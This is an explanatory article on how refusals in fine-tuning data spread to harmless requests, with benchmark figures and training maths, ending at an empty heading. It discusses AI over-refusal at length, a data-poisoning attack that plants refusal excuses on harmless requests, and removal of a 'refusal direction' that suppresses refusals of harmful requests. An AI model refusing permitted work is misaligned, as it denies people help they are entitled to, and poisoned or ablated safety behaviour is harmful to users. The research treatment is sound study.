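# Refusals in supervised fine-tuning data: how they spread to harmless requests, and how they are found and handled

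## What refusal-like replies are and how they enter fine-tuning data

Developers build chat assistants in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate target replies to a set of requests. Rounds of training on preferences or rewards often follow.

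Most target replies in fine-tuning data answer the request. Some decline it because it is dangerous, because nobody knows the answer, or because the writer was overcautious. A model trained on these refusals can also learn to refuse requests that it should answer. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke. The model replied that the request was harmful and illegal and that it could not explain how to obtain drugs. Researchers call this a false refusal, over-refusal or exaggerated safety.

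### How supervised fine-tuning works

An SFT dataset is a long list of pairs, each a request and a target reply. The number of pairs varies enormously. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 of them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used about 2.15 million for the instruct version of its open model Olmo 3, by the count in the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). For a single pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

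$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the target reply, and θ stands for the model's weights. At each position, the model uses the request and the reply so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the target reply's tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the total loss over the dataset.

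The loss is normally summed over the reply alone. The request serves as context, and the model isn't trained to predict it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), for example, describes training on 200,000 conversations from NVIDIA's post-training data, with the loss computed only on the assistant's turns.

The loss formula is the same whether or not the reply helps anyone. For any token *v*, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for *v* is the probability the model gave to *v*, minus 1 if *v* is the target token. Each training step therefore pushes the target token's score up and every other token's score down, whether the target reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry". SFT has no separate signal for marking a refusal as a mistake, so a bad refusal in the training data counts as a correct answer.

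Suppose a dataset holds ten copies of one request, nine with an answer and one with a refusal. The loss is lowest when the model gives the refusal a probability of one in ten. An assistant that samples from the model's probabilities would then refuse about a tenth of the time, while one that always picks the most likely next token would probably never refuse. Real datasets seldom repeat a request like this, so the model has to predict refusals from features that many requests share, such as their topic, their purpose or a word like "kill". The loss does not specify which of these features the model should use.

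### The kinds of refusal-like reply

The definition by von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, covers any pair of input and output in which the model partially or completely declines to comply. "Refusal-like reply" is a slightly wider term. It takes in every target reply that declines, deflects or fails to attempt the request, whatever the reason. Some invented examples give the range:

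| Kind | Request | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | How do I get past my neighbour's alarm while she is away? | I can't help with breaking into a home. |
| Summary refusal | Write a poem about gunpowder. | Sorry, I can't assist with that. |
| Missing knowledge | Who won our village chess cup in 1931? | I don't know. |
| Missing ability | What breed is the dog in this photo? | I can't view images. |
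| Missing input | Shorten this paragraph. (The paragraph follows.) | No input was provided. |
| Lecture in place of an answer | Which wine goes with lamb? | Alcohol carries serious health risks, and moderation matters. |
| Partial answer | Draft my will and tell me how many witnesses I need. | Many places require two witnesses. For the will itself, please see a lawyer. |

A summary refusal rejects the request without engaging with it, so the user never learns what was wrong with asking about gunpowder. The lecture contains no words of refusal, but it also leaves the question about wine unanswered.

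Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals by reason into 16 categories, grouped in two families. Should-not refusals are based on safety, law, privacy or policy, and their categories include information hazards, sexual or offensive content, and tasks that an operator's standing instructions forbid. In cannot refusals, the model lacks the knowledge, skill, tools or context to help. This family covers questions about events after the training data ended, questions that nobody can answer, requests with a false premise, and requests to fix code that the user forgot to paste.

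The families overlap. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user asking a text-only model for a graphic image. The model cannot draw it, and would have policy grounds to decline even if it could. They therefore dropped mutually exclusive categories and let one reply carry several labels.

Whatever reason a refusal gives, its text is often not enough to tell whether it is justified. "I can't view images" is correct only if the model can't accept images, and "No input was provided" is correct only if the user forgot to include the text. Whether a should-not refusal is justified depends on policy, about which developers, countries and users disagree, and von Recum and colleagues leave that judgement outside their work. A false refusal is the refusal of a request that the model should have answered. The opposite error, harmful compliance, is answering a request that the model should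 have refused.

### Routes into the data

Other models, called teachers, write most of the replies in recent open SFT sets. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 sent chat and safety requests to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained on the replies. For the instruct version, it replaced older replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, names OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 as teachers for instruction following. When a teacher declines a request, the refusal enters the training data unless a filter catches it. The model trained on that data then learns to follow a refusal policy that its developer may never have chosen. Copied refusals were a known problem by 2023, when the developer Eric Hartford began deleting them from open datasets before training.

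The number of refusals in fine-tuning data can depend heavily on which teacher model writes the replies. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless requests that look harmful. DeepSeek R1 complied with 87.5% of them, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half. The gap is probably much smaller on everyday chat, because the paper kept only requests that at least one model had refused.

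How a developer presents a request to the teacher also affects whether it refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, reports that Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of them under the baseline framing and 86.7% under another. A stray line in the collection prompt can therefore put refusals in a dataset as easily as the teacher's own training can.

Logs of real conversations bring refusals into fine-tuning data in two ways. If a model is trained on the logged replies, its data includes every refusal the original assistant gave. If a new teacher model answers the logged requests instead, it may still refuse those it can't fulfil, such as requests for pictures, live prices or comments on files that users forgot to attach. Ai2 took 302,406 requests for the instruct version of Olmo 3 from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Ai2 found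 that removing or reducing topics irrelevant to the model, such as requests to generate images, improved the model's behaviour in its informal tests. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a similar approach for an earlier model, in which NVIDIA took requests from the LMSYS chat logs and had a large Qwen3 model write the replies.

Teachers also describe their own limits, and those descriptions may not fit the student. A teacher whose training data ended in 2021 will decline a question about 2023 and cite its cutoff. If a student with newer training data imitates this reply, it learns to decline questions it could answer. The same happens with "I cannot browse the web" when the student has a search tool. *Olmo 3* lists a filter for this problem that drops examples mentioning other model developers or date cutoffs. Such a filter relies on telltale phrases, so it would presumably miss a bare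 "I don't have information about that."

People who write replies by hand also decline requests, because of policy, distaste or ignorance of the subject. In the clearest documented case, Zhou and colleagues deliberately included 13 requests with some degree of toxicity or malice among their 1,000 training examples. For each, they wrote a reply that rejected part or all of the request and explained why.

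### Refusals that developers add on purpose

Developers now routinely add safety examples to fine-tuning data. The instruct data for Olmo 3 includes 110,295 requests from three safety collections, about 5% of the total. The reasoning data for the smaller of the two Olmo 3 models includes 89,642 safety requests, just under 4%. The safety requests in the reasoning data come from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier Ai2 project.

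Those figures count requests and are a poor guide to how many replies refuse. The smallest of the three collections, CoCoNot, consists mainly of refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts it at roughly 10,000 refusal examples and 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests that resemble refusable ones but deserve an answer. Ai2 describes the second, WildGuardMix, as a moderation dataset, with 92,000 examples labelled for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses. The third, WildJailbreak, is a safety training set of 262,000 examples, and *Tulu 3* uses its test portion to check whether models answer benign requests and refuse unsafe ones. So some of the 110,295 requests probably have ordinary answers, while an unknown number of refusals are elsewhere, for instance in the chat data. The refusal share, the fraction of training examples whose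 target reply is a refusal, could be above or below 5%. Finding it requires reading or classifying the replies, as von Recum and colleagues did for several public datasets.

Replies labeled "safety" can also be unsafe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), an outside study of Dolci, the post-training data behind Olmo 3, found several samples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. It also measured a decline on safety benchmarks after preference training, the stage that follows SFT.

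Ai2 also adds "cannot" refusals on purpose. To train tool use, it had language models write 200,000 simulated dialogues, using prompts designed so that some dialogues end in a refusal because the assistant lacks the necessary information or tools.

NVIDIA's sets contain far less safety material. Nemotron Nano 2 has about 2,000 safety examples, drawn from both harmful and benign requests, alongside 1.5 million conversational ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports 4,000 safety examples, taken from the Nemotron 3 Nano data. Descriptions of the intended replies have become more detailed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes placing safety wrappers around unsafe requests so that the model learns to refuse them appropriately, using several refusal strategies and filtering the results with a content-safety classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) distinguishes three modes of response: offering support such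 as a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, and answering the benign part of a request while ignoring the malicious part. Under a broad definition, the refusal and the partial answer would count as refusal-like, and the helpline reply might too.

A classifier that checks only whether a reply is safe will pass refusals of harmless requests, because those refusals are safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for both unsafe replies and needless refusals. The developers gave a model their safety policy, sampled several replies to each request, and had another language model discard replies that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. After each round of training, they also searched for prompts that made the new model behave harmfully or refuse too much, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Safety-related examples, including harmless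 requests that resemble harmful ones, made up 1.6% of the final set.

### Measuring false refusal and harmful compliance

Researchers measure false refusal with pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the earliest widely used collection, has 250 of them in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with a second, dangerous meaning ("kill a Python process"), another uses violent words in a safe context such as a video game, and others ask about historical atrocities, definitions or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues then made small edits to these prompts to produce 200 clearly unsafe counterparts, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

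Later collections are larger. Zhang and colleagues compare several of them, using the average refusal rate across one fixed group of models:

| Collection | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe part) | 250 | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 40.5% |

The same models refuse six times as often on FalseReject as on OR-Bench. Much of the difference arises because FalseReject includes only prompts that at least one model refused. A false-refusal rate is therefore meaningful only when the prompt collection is named, and rates from different collections are not comparable.

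To measure the opposite error, researchers count how often the model complies with harmful requests from sets such as AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench. Neither count means much alone. Let *F* be the share of pseudo-harmful prompts that a model refuses and *H* the share of harmful prompts that it answers. A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score, *H* = 0, but also has *F* = 1, and a model that answers everything has the reverse. A model that refuses at random with probability *q* has *F* = *q* and *H* = 1 − *q*, so it can reach any value of either number without telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *F* + *H* is 1 for all three models, so 1 − *F* − *H* is a rough measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of request.

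In XSTest's 2023 results, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model, without a system prompt, fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows the same thing with a single base model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on two differently worded versions of the same 256 safety replies. Both resulting models complied with 2% of AdvBench requests, so a safety test on that set alone would not distinguish them. On XSTest's safe prompts, one model complied with 39% and the other with 71%. Their separation scores were 0.37 and 0.69, respectively. The more helpful model was slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct, where it complied with 6% of requests, compared with 2% for the other model.

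Kim and Kim also compute an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of pseudo-harmful prompts that the model answers) and precision (the share of all its answers that went to harmless prompts). Precision depends on how many harmful and harmless prompts are in the test, so F1 scores from test sets with different numbers of each cannot be compared either.

Partial answers are a problem for all of these measures. Röttger and colleagues gave them a separate category and sorted the replies by hand. One reply only suggested decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, which they counted as a full refusal. Another objected to "killing time" but then suggested ways to pass the time, which they counted as a partial refusal. Kim and Kim do not count partial refusals or overcautious replies to harmless prompts as compliance. Zhang and colleagues report a second score that accepts a partial answer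 if it engages constructively and avoids harm, which raises DeepSeek R1's score from 87.5% to 99.7%.

Published safety scores often combine the two errors or hide one of them. *Tulu 3* reports an overall accuracy across several benchmarks, some of which also reward compliance with benign requests, so improvement on one error can mask a decline on the other. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases of four model families on a harmfulness scale that puts refusals in the lowest category. Claude models scored low on harm partly because they refused most often, and the study concludes that such scores should be read alongside refusal rates.

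Raw refusal rates have the same weakness. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of 180 trials under the baseline framing, including 55 of the 60 trials in the benign tier, though these come from only 12 distinct prompts. Without the breakdown by risk, the overall rate could be mistaken for vigilance about dangerous biology. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all trials, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the model judges requests well or will answer anything.

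## How much refusal data produces false refusals, and whether it is the cause

Refusals make up a small part of most fine-tuning sets, so their importance depends on how far the effect of a few can spread. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by fine-tuning the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with different numbers of safety examples. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with replies written by a language model. The safety requests began as questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction ("How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide) and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal.

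### More examples, fewer harmful replies and more false refusals

Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. The average harmfulness of its replies began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, later repeated the recipe on four base models and counted harmful replies to four sets of harmful prompts, 518 prompts in all. Added up over the four sets, their counts are:

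| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Share of the mix | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 50 | 16 | 15 | 27 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 27 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 14 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the smallest amount of refusal data, most of the failures were on hate speech. LLaMA 7B gave 70 of its 80 harmful replies on that set, and it failed on only four of the malicious instructions.

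False refusals rose over the same range. Bianchi and colleagues tested for them with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mix, the model responded to more than half of the prompts with exaggerated caution. They plotted the results for smaller amounts but didn't give exact figures. With 50 prompts, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single rate.

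Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on the reading test BoolQ without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and its scores on two other multiple-choice tests changed as little. These tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, so the model never writes a reply in which it could refuse.

Training data can also contain more safety examples than the developer added on purpose. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on conversations from the Open Assistant project, and found 24 unsafe replies out of 50, compared with 44 for LLaMA fine-tuned on Alpaca alone. They concluded that the Open Assistant data already contained some safety examples. Models pick up deflections as well as plain refusals. MPT-7B-chat often answered harmful instructions with "I'm not sure what you're asking" or a request to rephrase, both common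 replies in one of its training datasets.

The form of the training requests also affects what models refuse. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions instead of the instructions rewritten from them, the models complied with harmful instructions more often. Refusals learned from questions such as "How do I break into a house?" carried over only partly to commands to write a guide to doing it.

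Kim and Kim provide exact false-refusal figures at four doses, for newer base models. They paired harmful requests with bare refusals, which give no reason, and measured how many of XSTest's safe prompts each model then answered in full:

| Safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| 512 | 32% | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
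| 2,048 | 16% | 41% | 40% | 20% |

Llama loses two thirds of its compliance with harmless requests between the smallest number of refusal examples and the largest. Gemma loses ten points by 512 examples, then levels off. The extra examples add almost no safety, because with 256 of them all four models already comply with 5% or less of the harmful AdvBench requests. Llama's separation score, with AdvBench as the harmful set, drops from 0.45 to 0.15.

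When each refusal also gave a reason, the number of refusals in the training data mattered much less. Llama answered 39% of the safe prompts after training on 256 such examples and 35% after 2,048, and the other three models' answer rates fell by two to six percentage points.

These amounts of refusal data are far above normal practice. The main experiment used only 1,024 ordinary examples, and if that number stayed fixed, the safety share ran from 20% to 67%, compared with about 5% for Ai2's Olmo 3. Neither Kim and Kim nor Bianchi and colleagues can separate the effect of the number of refusals from the effect of their share, since both rise together when the ordinary data stays the same. The amount of refusal data also predicts false refusals poorly across datasets. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the same safe prompts and 7% of AdvBench prompts. It very probably went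 through far more safety training than any model in the table, but with a different mix of data and further stages after SFT.

### Refusals planted on harmless requests

In these experiments, nearly every refusal in the training data was justified, and the false refusals were a side effect. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) instead tested whether an attacker could make a model less helpful by planting refusals of harmless requests in its training data.

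"On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning" replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 ordinary examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the replacements after receiving each original request with an added instruction to explain why it could not answer. That instruction was then deleted from the stored example, leaving a harmless request followed by a fluent, plausible excuse. The paper trained three sizes of Meta's OPT model on the altered data and tested them on about 15,000 human-written requests from a separate collection.

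The refusals spread to requests the models had never seen, and became more common as the share of planted refusals in the training data grew. One model declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to real-time information. Another would not help with a broken air conditioner, saying it had no access to the device. A model trained on the unaltered data answered these requests normally.

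For comparison, the researchers planted one fixed refusal sentence in place of the varied excuses. Their main measure counted only refusals that gave a reason, so it can't show how far the fixed sentence spread. A second measure, which scores how closely a reply's meaning matches the request, allows a rough estimate. The planted sentence scored 0.04 in the training data, against 0.62 for the original answers. With the sentence planted in 10% of the training data, the average score of test replies fell from 0.68 to 0.60 for the largest model and from 0.68 to 0.58 for the smallest. If the sentence scored as low on the test requests, about 12% of the largest model's replies and 16% of the smallest's were refusals. The same calculation with 5% planted gives 3% to 5%. On this estimate, the share of refusals in the models' replies to new requests was about the same as in their training data.

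That is more than one might expect from models that always chose the most likely next token, since answers far outnumbered refusals in their training data. But answers begin in many ways and refusals in only a few, so the first token of a refusal can be the most likely one even when most of the probability is on answering. Once the model has begun a refusal, the rest follows. The measurements do not show how much of the effect comes from this, but it would allow a fairly small share of refusals in the training data to have visible consequences.

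The researchers also found almost no change on general benchmarks. The middle-sized model scored 25.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both with and without the planted refusals. But MMLU has four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and the model's score had almost no room to fall. The stable scores are therefore weak evidence that the planted refusals left other abilities intact.

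Both kinds of experiment changed the training data but kept the base model and training method the same, so the added refusals caused the extra false refusals. The experiments don't show whether such refusals are the only cause, or even the main one in ordinary models.

### Models that learned to refuse without examples

Lu and colleagues argue that refusal examples are not the cause of false refusals. They trained models to avoid harmful replies without showing them examples of safe replies, and the models still refused harmless prompts.

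Their method starts by fine-tuning a base model on Alpaca alone and letting it answer harmful prompts. From its replies they kept 1,000 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They then returned to the base model and trained it on two things at once: 20,000 Alpaca examples with the usual SFT loss, and the 1,000 harmful replies with a penalty that makes those replies less likely. The simpler of their two penalties, for a request *x* and a harmful reply *y*, is

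$$-\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The penalty is close to zero when the model assigns the harmful reply a low probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. It does not distinguish between any other replies, even if one is harmful and differs only slightly in wording.

The second penalty takes meaning into account. Each token *v* has a vector *e*(*v*) of length 1, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. At each position *t* of the harmful reply, the penalty compares the vector of the harmful token with the average vector of the model's prediction:

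$$-\sum_{t}\Bigl\lVert\, e(y_t) - \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e(v) \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Lowering this quantity increases the distance between the two vectors, which moves the model away from the harmful token and tokens with similar meanings. A weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the ordinary SFT loss.

After LLaMA 7B had trained for 500 steps with either penalty, the moderation tool flagged none of its replies to the 518 harmful prompts. With only 100 harmful examples, the second penalty left five harmful replies, compared with 80 for Bianchi and colleagues' recipe.

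Lu and colleagues then ran XSTest on the models at successive points in training. Early on, the models seldom refused safe prompts but were still unsafe. As they became safer, they refused more safe prompts. The same happened with the comparison models, which were trained with safe replies in place of the harmful ones. On a plot of false refusals against safety, the points from all the methods fell along one curve. The pattern held for all four base models. Lu and colleagues conclude that including refusal examples is not the cause of over-refusal.

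The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The models refused safe prompts without having trained on any refusal examples, so such examples are not necessary for false refusals. The experiment does not settle whether they are sufficient. The comparison models, which did learn from refusals, also refused safe prompts, so both kinds of training can produce false refusals. Ruling out refusal examples as a cause would require adding them to a dataset and finding no increase in false refusals, but Bianchi and colleagues found a large increase.

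The "no refusals" condition may still include a few refusals. A language model wrote its 20,000 Alpaca replies, and some may decline or ask for missing input. A handful of such replies would hardly explain why false refusals increase with the penalty.

The shared curve is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above some cut-off. Training that lowers the cut-off, whether it uses refusals or penalties, will make the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones that look like them. Every method that changes only the cut-off will then move the model along the same curve, because the curve's shape depends only on the scores. On this reading, refusal examples are one of several ways to move along the curve, and the deeper problem is that the model gives requests like "kill a Python process" too high a danger score.

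Kim and Kim's results show that changing the replies can also shift the curve. They removed the refusal statement from each safety reply and left only the reason, such as why the act is illegal and dangerous. After training on 2,048 of these examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 16% after training on the same number of bare refusals. Both versions were about equally safe, complying with at most 2% of AdvBench requests and practically none of those in MaliciousInstruct. Lu and colleagues tested the same base model, so their single curve holds for the methods they compared but is not a general limit.

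They also tried to fix the problem, guessing that models react to alarming words more than to meaning. They added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer from Mixtral, another model. The resulting models were less safe than before, and raising the penalty to compensate made LLaMA 7B produce non-English answers. In a later replication with 20,000 ordinary and 1,000 refusal examples, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of refusals to how similar harmful and harmless prompts are to the model.

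### Refusals in base models

The penalties in the 2024 experiment only lower the probability of harmful replies. Which other replies become more likely depends on the probabilities the base model already gave them, so the refusals probably came from pretraining.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful instructions before any chat training. The experiments tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, using a format that marks who is speaking. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average the base models refused 48% of the instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%. This method misses refusals that are worded differently, which are more likely from a base model, and wrongly counts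 replies that apologise and then comply.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. When the prompt also included a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, although often by claiming that it did not understand or was unable to help. A base model continues text, and it continues a conversation with an assistant differently from a bare command. This may explain why *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states flatly that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Its comparison of base and chat models gave the base models the instruction with no text before it.

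That paper introduced a way to look for refusal inside a model. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The refusal direction **r** is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding **r** to the activations while the model runs makes refusal more likely. To remove it, researchers subtract from each activation **c** the part that lies along **r**, where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1:

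$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} - (\mathbf{c}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

In chat models, removing the direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests. The 2024 paper found that the direction taken from a chat model also separates harmful from harmless instructions in the corresponding base model. It interprets this as evidence that fine-tuning uses a representation the base model already has.

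A direction that separates the two kinds of instruction might only represent that a topic is dangerous, so the experiments on the three base models tested whether it also causes refusals. Adding the direction, taken from either the base or the chat version, raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and it could also make base models refuse harmless Alpaca requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. In those two families, fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism the models learned in pretraining.

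LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Adding the direction made the base model refuse more often, but removing it did not stop the refusals. The base model refused briefly and bluntly or claimed it wasn't competent to answer, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed more in this model, or the base model may have been too weak to behave consistently.

There are several competing explanations for how refusals get into pretraining:

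- **Chatbot text.** Since late 2022 the web has filled with replies from ChatGPT, refusals among them, and newer base models may have learned from these. This fits Qwen and Gemma. It does not fit LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release and which still refused about half of the harmful requests.
- **Instruction data in pretraining.** Alibaba has described mixing instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models into the pretraining data of Qwen2. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, it was not a base model in the traditional sense.
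- **Filtering.** Google filtered the pretraining data of Gemma 2 to reduce unsafe text. Such filtering removes examples of people helping with harmful requests, which leaves refusal as a relatively likelier continuation.
- **Ordinary human writing.** People on the internet often write that they are sorry and can't help, or don't know how. An assistant that turns down a criminal request is also a plausible character in a text.

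LLaMA 1 makes the last of these explanations hard to dismiss. But the experiments did not vary the pretraining data, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

### What fine-tuning data still has to explain

The base-model results concern harmful requests, so they do not show that base models also refuse harmless ones. A model that declines to help with a burglary before fine-tuning may still explain how to kill weeds.

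Ordinary fine-tuning can also suppress that tendency. The base LLaMA 7B model, placed in an assistant's role, refused about half of the harmful instructions. After fine-tuning on 20,000 Alpaca examples without added safety data, it gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide. Training on answers alone seems to teach a model to answer nearly everything, and adding a few hundred refusals is enough to reverse this for harmful requests.

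*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B before and after training it to refuse harmful political requests, using refusals the model had generated itself. In the version that kept the most hard prompts, refusals of the political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe responses on a broader set of safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. False refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, although XSTest mostly concerns other topics. The model's earlier training was the same in both measurements, so pretraining alone can't account for this 72-point increase.

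Pretraining probably explains why a model can refuse at all, and why it can learn to refuse when training only penalises harmful answers. Fine-tuning data strongly influences how readily the model refuses and how well it distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. Deleting every refusal from an SFT set should therefore reduce false refusals but may not eliminate them, particularly if a later stage of training penalises harmful replies. Measuring the reduction in a realistic dataset requires retraining, which tests on OLMo models have since done.

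## How training on one refusal makes others more likely

The simplest case is a request that appears many times in the training data, sometimes with an answer and sometimes with a refusal. Let *r* be the share of copies with a refusal and *q* the probability that the model refuses. Leaving aside differences in wording, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -r\log q - (1-r)\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at *q* = *r*, as in the earlier example of ten copies. With one refusal among 20 copies and *q* at 5%, the refusal pushes up the model's raw score for refusing with a strength of 1 − *q*, or 0.95. The 19 answers each push it down with a strength of 0.05, for a total of 0.95. One refusal can balance 19 answers because an example's push is stronger when its target reply is less probable.

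A model that samples from its probabilities will then refuse a share *r* of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, may produce a refusal every time or never, depending on how the answers begin. Suppose that every refusal starts with "Sorry" and that the most common opening word among the answers starts a share *a* of them. "Sorry" is then the most likely first token when

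$$r > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

If all the answers start with the same word, *a* is 1, and the greedy model refuses only when refusals make up more than half of the copies. If only a tenth of the answers start with the most common opening, the threshold falls to about 9%. If 10% of the copies were refusals in that case, the sampling model would refuse one time in ten and the greedy model would refuse every time.

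Released models sometimes respond differently to the same harmful request. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each setting. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. When the models sampled from their unaltered probabilities, the label changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. With greedy decoding it still changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text. Inconsistent responses to such requests in the training data could explain this, but Larsen did not examine that data.

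### Why a few short refusals carry so much weight

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 refusals of 20 tokens each and 20,000 answers of 200 tokens each. The lengths are illustrative, but the counts match one of the mixes in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. The refusals make up 20,000 of about 4 million target tokens, or 0.5%. But every reply has one first token, so refusals make up 1,000 of the 21,000 first tokens, or 4.8%.

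The first token largely determines whether the model refuses. After "I'm sorry, but I", a language model already gives "can't" a probability close to 1, so training on that token barely changes the weights. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason safety training mostly changes the start of a reply, even though the training data contains the whole refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) had found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that later positions stay close to the base model.

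Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and whether they will refuse can often be predicted from its first token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Given the activations at that token for one request the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe rated the refused request as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the text of the token did far worse.

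Refusals can carry even more weight depending on how the training code combines the loss. If the code sums over all tokens, each first token counts the same. If it averages within each reply, so that long and short replies count equally, a token in a 20-token refusal weighs ten times as much as a token in a 200-token answer. In the example, refusals then hold a third of the total weight on first tokens instead of 4.8%. If all 21,000 examples used the same request, the model would learn to open with a refusal about a third of the time. Two teams could therefore train on identical data and get different refusal rates just because their code combines the loss differently.

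### How a refusal reaches other requests

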